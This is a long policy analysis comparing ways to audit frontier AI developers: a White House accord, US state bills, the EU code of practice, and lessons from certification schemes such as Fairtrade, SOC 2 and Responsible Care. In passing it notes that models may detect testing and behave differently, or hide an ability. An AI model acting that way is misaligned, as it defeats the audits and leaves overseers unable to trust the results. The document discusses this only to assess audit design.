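| The end of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee check compliance |

Each company has four weeks to find an auditor, who will start a month before the company must have minimum standards for its controls. An auditor hired in December will therefore have little to audit against at first besides the company's existing policies. It could be most useful in January by criticising the draft standards, but it would then be helping to design what it later has to judge.

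The companies' promise sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A three-month AAL-1 audit that started in January would end around the beginning of April, and an AAL-2 audit would take longer. A company that hires an auditor by December 31 will have kept its promise even if the auditor never reports. The first real evidence will be whether the companies name their auditors and describe the access they gave them.

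The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that the auditor is "to monitor model safety". Read literally, this suggests continuing work rather than a single visit, and continuing work would be closer to the higher assurance levels. But the companies can probably satisfy this wording with much less.

### State laws

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. Several states have acted or considered acting instead.

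California came close to requiring audits before the current wave of bills. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require audits. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside evaluators, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

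Illinois SB 315 goes further and provides for independent audits every year. A legal duty removes one of the accord's main weaknesses, that a developer can decline to take part or leave when an audit becomes inconvenient. Competing companies would also bear the same cost.

A yearly audit is well suited to checking how a developer makes decisions and guards its models, because these change slowly. But a developer may release several models between audits, and the auditor would see most of them only after the public had started using them. Brundage and colleagues' system of extra reviews when a model changes would cover this gap.

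A law that requires audits needs people who can do them, and two California bills concern these auditors. SB 813 deals with standards for auditors, while AB 1405 deals with a register of them, which the bill's 2025 version had a state agency run. That version also let the public report misconduct by registered auditors. A register would help customers learn whether an auditor has a bad record, which buyers of SOC 2 reports struggle to do, but it would not by itself show that the auditor is competent.

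An early version of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to take part. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and a certified developer would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm its AI caused. That benefit would have been far larger than the slightly reduced fines a GDPR certificate might bring. But developers might have received this protection after only a shallow check. Brundage and colleagues warn that such broad protection could leave almost everyone worse off.

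Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study, a cautious choice for a state with few frontier developers. The study could produce evidence that other states lack, but it gives developers no reason to hire an auditor now.

Congress could also override state laws. Federal lawmakers have already tried to do this with state AI rules, and a federal law overriding them could end the Illinois audits without replacing them.

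### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must follow the Act either way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

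Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators for their most powerful models, including after release. The two main exceptions are when a model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it means a developer loses little if the shortage continues.

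The code covers evaluations of models more than audits of companies. An evaluator might test whether a model helps people make weapons without checking whether managers overruled the safety team. But the code does give evaluators a role in a legal system that can punish developers, and the White House accord does not.

Meta refused to sign the European code but signed the American accord. Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite. Companies that object to one arrangement don't necessarily object to outside checks. Their reasons may have more to do with the legal consequences or the politics of signing. Chinese developers have signed neither.

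### Voluntary, licensed or publicly funded

Supporters of voluntary auditing can argue that audit methods are too immature to write into law. No detailed, widely accepted criteria exist for judging a frontier developer, so a law written today could force auditors to keep using poor tests for years. Voluntary audits let companies try different approaches, and lawmakers can later copy the best. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open.

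Trump defends self-policing on different grounds, arguing that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. This is partly true, but it is a better reason to train auditors than to do without them. METR and the government institutes have already found useful things with limited access.

Voluntary auditing is weak because the developer chooses the auditor, the questions and how much to publish. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Trump's opposition to a federal law also weakens one motive for joining, the wish to head off legislation, which helped privacy seals grow at first. The accord may do better because the president has asked six companies by name, and a broken promise is easier to notice among six companies than among thousands.

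Licensing would address the question of who is qualified to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of public companies. It would be a non-profit that could pay its staff more than a government agency can, but the government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

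Licensing might shrink a profession that is already too small. Accountants know how to test controls and handle conflicts of interest, but few of them can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Machine learning researchers have the opposite problem. Brundage and colleagues would let people without a licence do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which seems a reasonable compromise.

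Developers would also still pay their auditors under a licensing scheme. Licensing accountants did not prevent the allegations about Delve's SOC 2 reports. Licensing makes bad work riskier for the auditor, but a lenient auditor may still win more business until someone notices.

Public funding would free auditors from depending on developers' fees. One option is for governments to do the auditing themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute partly does now. Governments can also see classified information about weapons. But they struggle to match what developers pay AI experts, and Brundage and colleagues worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. A government that uses a developer's models for defence, or wants to win a race with another country, may not be neutral either.

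In another version, developers pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire private auditors. The payments would be small relative to revenue. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimate.

The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

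The result is encouraging, but the experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment and central payment may not fully explain it. A second person can also check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous an AI model is.

A public clearinghouse for frontier audits could use much of the Gujarat design. It would collect the fees, assign an auditor to each developer, store the full reports and publish summaries in a standard form, so customers could compare companies in one place. Developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose their next contract for writing a harsh report.

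With so few auditors, the clearinghouse would often have to send the same people to rival companies, and developers would worry about auditors passing their secrets to competitors. Random assignment would also work badly for specialist tasks, since perhaps only two or three teams can properly test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The full reports would describe the weaknesses of every leading model, so the clearinghouse would need security at least as good as the developers' own.

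## How the schemes compare

This table compares 16 schemes by who played each of the four roles, how far the scheme spread, and what happened when a sponsor left.

| Scheme | Funder | Law or regulator | Large buyer | First movers | Take-up | When a sponsor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, EU | Governments, per hectare | Legal definition, 1993 | None dominant | Growers' groups | 11.1% of farmland (2024) | Not tested across the EU |
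| Organic, US | Mostly farmers | Legal definition, 2002 | None dominant | Growers' groups | 6.1% of food sales (2025) | Has not left |
| Fairtrade | Charities, then licence fees | None | Supermarkets | Starbucks, later Cadbury | 2% of world coffee (2024) | Cadbury and KitKat left; British coffee volumes still grew |
| FSC (forests) | Foundations, then fees | None | B&Q, Home Depot | Big Swedish forest companies | 3.9% of world forest (2024) | Grants dwindled; area still grew |
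| MSC (fish) | Foundations, then logo fees | None | Unilever, then Walmart | Alaska salmon fishery | 19.5% of wild catch, down from 20.6% | Unilever sold most of its European frozen food; growth continued |
| Energy Star | Congress | Act of 2005 | Federal agencies | Apple, IBM, HP | Over a fifth of new US homes (2024) | US closure failed; EU version ended in 2018 |
| Performance Track | EPA | Fewer inspections | None | None prominent | Several hundred sites | Closed in 2009 |
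| Cyber Essentials | Certified firms | None | Central government | None prominent | About 3% of employers (2026) | Has not left |
| Singapore device label | State agency | Compulsory for routers, 2022 | None | Google, Asus | 516 products (2026) | Has not left |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Private administrators | FCC | Federal agencies, from 2027 | Amazon, Samsung (pledges) | None | Lead administrator resigned; further delay |
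| US privacy seals | Member companies | Threat of a law | None | Microsoft | 8% of sampled sites (2000) | TRUSTe stayed flat; BBBOnLine closed |
| GDPR seals | Certified firms | GDPR, 2018 | None | None prominent | Few firms; no count | Has not left |
| PCI DSS | Merchants, plus Visa's bonuses to banks | None | Card networks, through banks | None prominent | 77% of largest US merchants (2007) | Has not left |
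| SOC 2 | Audited firms | None | Thousands of companies | None prominent | Probably tens of thousands of firms | No single sponsor to leave |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified firms | None | Some business customers | AWS, Google, Microsoft | Perhaps 400 certificates (2026) | Too new |
| AIUC-1 | Investors | None | None known to require it | UiPath, ElevenLabs | No count | Too new |

*Take-up is the latest figure, with the earlier peak where it has since fallen. The shares measure different things, so they don't allow a ranking. The fish figures include fisheries still under assessment.*

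### Can a scheme spread without a sponsor?

A scheme can spread without a government making firms join, as Fairtrade, the FSC, the MSC, PCI DSS and SOC 2 all did. It is harder to show that a scheme can spread without any sponsor, because charities, foundations, supermarkets or card networks backed the first four and could make joining worthwhile for the firms they wanted to recruit.

SOC 2 comes closest to a counterexample to the claim that every scheme needs a sponsor, because its customers act separately and most are small. Counting them all together as a sponsor would make the claim true by definition, since ordinary demand would then count as sponsorship. If a sponsor has to be one powerful actor, or a few acting together, SOC 2 refutes the claim. But its early customers were very large companies, so it may still help if a large customer wants the certificate at the start.

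A SOC 2 report is useful to the first customer who reads it, even if no one else has heard of SOC 2, but a Fairtrade mark is worth almost nothing if shoppers don't recognise it. In the 100-firm market, SOC 2 corresponds to a certificate that is valuable from the start, and Fairtrade to one that gains its value from other members. This difference may explain which schemes need help better than the size of their sponsors does.

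In 2002 the Conservation and Community Investment Forum drew a stricter conclusion from 11 schemes, which it studied through interviews and published material. It defined success as broad market acceptance of ambitious standards, and thought this took either "a massive regulatory driver", as with organic food, or "extremely compelling economics", as with Energy Star. The FSC and MSC have grown a lot since then without either, but they haven't met that definition of success because most of the world's forest and fish are still uncertified.

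### When a sponsor is not enough

Cyber Essentials, the GDPR seals and the Cyber Trust Mark all have government backing but have stalled or grown slowly, so backing alone is not enough. In each case, the government gave most eligible firms little reason to join. The British contract rule for Cyber Essentials applies to few businesses, a GDPR seal barely reduces a fine, and American manufacturers can't yet get the Cyber Trust Mark. Singapore's market is smaller, but router makers couldn't sell there without its label.

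The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, found a similar pattern when it interviewed experts in fields such as aviation, cybersecurity and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) separates firms by how interested they are. Some join because of their values or brand, moderately interested firms need a commercial reason, and the least interested may need compulsory rules. This is expert opinion, but it fits the British figures, in which large firms are far more likely than small ones to hold Cyber Essentials.

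Even a strong buyer can fail to get its suppliers certified. The Conservation and Community Investment Forum reported that the seven leading industrial forest companies in the United States kept refusing FSC certification when Home Depot, their largest customer, pressed them to adopt it. They could refuse because they were few, dominated supply, and had a trade association with its own scheme.

### Which kind of sponsor works best

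None of these schemes spread just because a well-known company joined early. Microsoft's membership didn't bring most websites into TRUSTe, and pledges from Amazon and Samsung have done little to spread the Cyber Trust Mark. A famous member makes a mark more familiar, but that member's competitors still need a reason to pay for it.

Funders are good at getting a scheme started. *Moving Eco-Certification Mainstream* (Searle and Colby, 2004), a study for the non-profit consultancy Bridgespan, describes how Alaska's fisheries department faced a bill of up to $100,000 to have its salmon audited. The MSC and the Packard Foundation paid two thirds of it. Sales of labelled Alaskan salmon in Europe then reached $35 million.

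The same certificate achieved much less in America than in Britain. Certified fish made up 1.5% of the seafood sold through British shops and 0.05% in the United States. Few American retailers used the label, even when they sold the salmon. The grant had paid for one certificate valid in both countries, so the difference must lie in what retailers and their customers wanted. Searle and Colby found that people who run such schemes saw the buying policies of companies and governments as the key to reaching the mass market.

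Shoppers seem to matter less. In an account published by the ISEAL Alliance, a body for sustainability standards, the retailer Marks & Spencer says customers find it hard to favour certified goods because price, quality and design usually come first. The company now uses standards less in advertising and more to reassure business partners, campaigners and investors. It also buys more certified goods than before, because its customers expect everything it sells to be responsibly sourced.

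In *The Shadow of the Consumer*, Bullock and van der Ven (2020) try to explain why environmental labels kept spreading despite mixed evidence that shoppers would support them. According to Davidson College's summary, they argue that researchers look too narrowly at individual purchases, and that consumers also influence companies indirectly, as a public that companies imagine and try to please. This framework doesn't measure how large that influence is, but it fits Marks & Spencer's behaviour and suggests that a retailer may give up a label if it stops worrying about what the public thinks.

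A scheme's strictness may also depend on who sponsors it. Shoppers can use who sponsors an environmental label as a clue to how strict its rules are, according to research reported in LSE Business Review (2018).

### Can the sponsor leave?

Searle and Colby thought certification bodies would very likely need continuing grants, because setting standards and supervising certifiers had no obvious source of income. That forecast was wrong for the two schemes they studied most closely, the FSC and the MSC, which now rely almost entirely on fees.

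Funders can leave if fees replace their money. But both schemes kept large buyers. Walmart was arriving as Unilever shrank its frozen food business, and Fairtrade survived the loss of several big brands because it still had supermarkets.

A sponsor that owns the scheme is much harder to replace than one that doesn't, which is why Performance Track and the European version of Energy Star closed. TRUSTe is an intermediate case. Its membership held steady while the web grew, so its share of websites must have fallen.

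None of the 16 schemes kept growing after losing every sponsor. The take-off point in the 100-firm market, beyond which a scheme needs no help, therefore remains theoretical. We can't locate it by studying real schemes that passed from one sponsor to another.

### Who joins, and whether they change

Take-up shows how many firms joined a scheme, but not whether joining changed them. The most careful test of this concerns Responsible Care, the safety programme that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster. The trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

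In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the government's public inventory of toxic emissions for 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

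Larger and better-known companies, and those that mainly made chemicals, were more likely to belong. These firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than similar non-members, and more of them worked in the more polluting branches of the industry. After joining, they reduced their pollution no faster than other firms, and in some tests more slowly.

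The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. It disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies only on the few firms that joined late or left early. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. But no version of the test showed that the programme helped.

The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One explanation is that membership shielded firms from campaigners, who turned to the firms outside. If so, a programme could coincide with real improvement across an industry without changing its own members. The programme later moved towards outside verification, and King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise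 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping it to improve.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash then compared four trade association programmes, using more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox calls it speculation that expulsions explain the difference, and with only four programmes, any other difference between them could account for the result. The explanation is consistent with the contrast between TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, where the seal with stricter entry checks had the more trustworthy members.

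The EPA's 33/50 programme is some evidence against the view that schemes need penalties. From 1991 the agency invited firms to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. Matus describes how firms chose their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them, yet cut more than non-participants did, and EPA met its overall target of a 50% cut a year early. Firms that already planned to cut may have been the keenest to join, which would exaggerate the programme's apparent effect. Outsiders could also check participants' emissions, which firms already had to report to the public inventory, whereas they couldn't see the management practices that Responsible Care asked for.

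Most schemes have had no test as good as these. *Toward Sustainability* (2012), a review of certification for natural resources, looked for evidence of effects and found few studies, most of them weakly designed. According to RESOLVE's *Certification Assessment releases final report* (2012), a committee of 12 people from business, campaign groups and universities worked on the review for more than two years, and 30 reviewers checked the result. That process is good at finding what experts agree on, but it can't make up for missing studies.

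Some critics have judged certification without waiting for the evidence. According to BusinessGreen's *Beyond certification*, Scott Poynton of TFT, a non-profit that works with companies on their supply chains, argues in a book that certification has had over 20 years to improve the management of natural resources and has become part of the problem. He cites the worsening state of the planet, but that depends on much more than certified forests and farms, and could have been worse without them.

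### The schemes that vanished

Any comparison of well-known schemes leaves out those that failed before anyone studied them. The National Academies list nine environmental codes that seven American trade associations started between 1989 and 1996. Among them, Responsible Care and the forest industry's SFI have attracted much attention, while Coatings Care and Quest for the Best are probably little known outside their industries.

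The missing failures can make sponsors look much less useful than they are. Suppose 100 schemes start. Governments back 20 of them and half of those spread, while the other 80 have no sponsor and only four spread. Governments keep records, so a researcher can find all ten of their failures. Private schemes leave fewer records, so the researcher finds only about eight of their 76 failures. The documented success rate is then 50% with a sponsor and 33% without one, but the true rate without one is 5%.

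The bias can also work the other way, since a sponsor that arrives late may get the credit for a scheme's earlier growth.

The Conservation and Community Investment Forum's 2002 list of 11 schemes is useful because it was made before the results were known. At least seven of the schemes still operate, some under new names. The Marine Aquarium Council, which certified fish for home aquariums, no longer does, even though it had money from foundations and the industry and faced a threat of regulation, as American officials had recommended a law restricting trade in some reef species.

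The council's scheme required divers to catch the fish with nets instead of cyanide, on a reef that scientists monitored, and shops to keep certified fish in a separate tank with its own pump and filter. Baker (2008), in *MAC a Failure?*, quotes a notice in which the conservation group Reef Check withdrew its support that January because the certification programme had failed. People in the trade later blamed poor leadership and poor design. Those mistakes might have mattered less with a large buyer, but the aquarium trade had no equivalent of Walmart.

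Even this list favours survivors, since the study was written for foundations, which tend to hear about the more promising schemes. The study also found more than 100 competing green labels in ecotourism alone, most of which were never studied individually.

### How far AI resembles these markets: few sellers

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a sponsor can talk to all of them directly, just as Visa could concentrate on its 326 largest American merchants. Their small number also gives the companies a shared interest in safety. Lenox describes an industry's reputation as common property that any member can damage, so each developer has some reason to want the others checked.

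The forest industry shows the opposite danger, that a few dominant sellers can together refuse a strict scheme and replace it with one they control. If every AI developer refuses a strict scheme, a government that wants the best models can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere.

Certificates for AI agents are a different market with many sellers, and SOC 2 is a better comparison there. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that buyers could likewise make AI certification compulsory in practice, without a law. They write for the Digital Trust Council and advocate certification, but they cite a survey that suggests some demand. Of 56 venture capital investors, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, and only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

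Buyers can want information about a product without insisting on a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten AI governance tools, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, on criteria such as independent checking and how clearly the result informs buyers. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored strongly on informing buyers. Few of the companies that could apply for that label hold it, so informing buyers clearly didn't create demand for the label.

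### People who are harmed but don't buy

Matus distinguishes between two problems that labels try to solve. One is that buyers can't see what they are getting. The other is that production harms people who take no part in the sale, a negative externality. A label can fix the first by informing buyers, but it helps with the second only if buyers care enough about those people to pay for their protection.

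Companies are firmest in enforcing the schemes that protect them. A SOC 2 report protects the data of the customer that asks for it, and PCI DSS protects the card system's money. Fairtrade, the FSC and the MSC mostly protect other people or nature, and they depend on retailers that care about their reputations.

The worst feared harms from frontier AI, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, would fall largely on people other than the developer and its customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and would prevent $500 million of expected damage to the public, but customers would pay only $5 million more for the safer model. Even with a perfectly accurate certificate, the developer would lose $45 million by adding the safeguard. A law or liability for the damage could lead the developer to add it, but better information for customers could not.

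Voluntary schemes might still work for AI. Some AI failures harm customers, such as an agent leaking their files, and safeguards against these may also protect outsiders. Developers might also pay to avoid blame for a disaster. Forest certification shows that fear for their reputations can lead companies to join a scheme, but can still leave most of the market uncertified.

### A changing product and unreliable tests

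AIUC-1 includes quarterly retests because an AI product may change soon after certification. CDEI's interviews found the same problem in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates may go out of date sooner. A scheme can also assess the whole organisation and how it handles changes, as SOC 2 does, or keep checking products after release. Airlines must report accidents and drug companies watch for side effects in patients, but the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues.

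AI also has a problem that those industries don't, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and may behave differently. A test may therefore not show how a model acts in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept this but argue that certification is feasible because developers already produce much of the necessary evidence, including test results. If the tests are unreliable, an outside certifier who confirms the results will confirm their errors too. Incident records and monitoring logs are better evidence because they come from real use.

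CDEI also found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a field's governance to mature, after principles, standards and testing methods. It concluded in 2023 that voluntary AI certificates might be premature, partly because standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 were unfinished. That standard now exists, which weakens the objection for management systems, but the objection still applies to tests of what a model can do.

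Organic certification and Energy Star both began with rough standards and improved them while certifying. This suggests that AI safety certification could start before its tests are perfect, since waiting would mean gaining no practical experience. But starting early is riskier for AI, because a mistaken assurance about a dangerous model could do far more harm than a mistaken label on a fridge, which wastes some electricity.

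### Nuclear power and aviation

Industries with rare but terrible accidents may resemble frontier AI more than any market for labels does. American nuclear operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects their plants. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. According to research King and Lenox cite, private inspection worked partly because a regulator was ready to act on the findings.

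Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies and could harm many outsiders. But AI developers compete intensely. Regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. The American nuclear regulator could also close a reactor, whereas no American regulator has clear power to shut down a model. The European Commission's power to fine developers is a closer equivalent.

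In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes to work out who should check advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Under public supervision, private auditors could review management and security and run tests that only send a model questions. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public staff for this work, as they do for nuclear safety.

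Their division of labour uses private firms where other industries already have experienced auditors. It assumes that public bodies can get access to the developers' systems, which a voluntary scheme can't guarantee. CDEI suggests a similar split by subject, with compulsory rules for safety and voluntary certificates for qualities such as fairness and the ability to explain a decision.

CDEI points out that accidents are extremely rare in aviation and nuclear power, where governments impose the rules. Compulsory checking probably deserves some of the credit, but engineers in both fields also had decades of accident investigations to learn from. Rules for AI would start from a much shorter record of such investigations. It would also be hard to tell whether the rules worked. King and Lenox needed a public emissions inventory and thousands of plants to compare before they could find that Responsible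 Care had not helped, and frontier AI has no such inventory and only a few developers.
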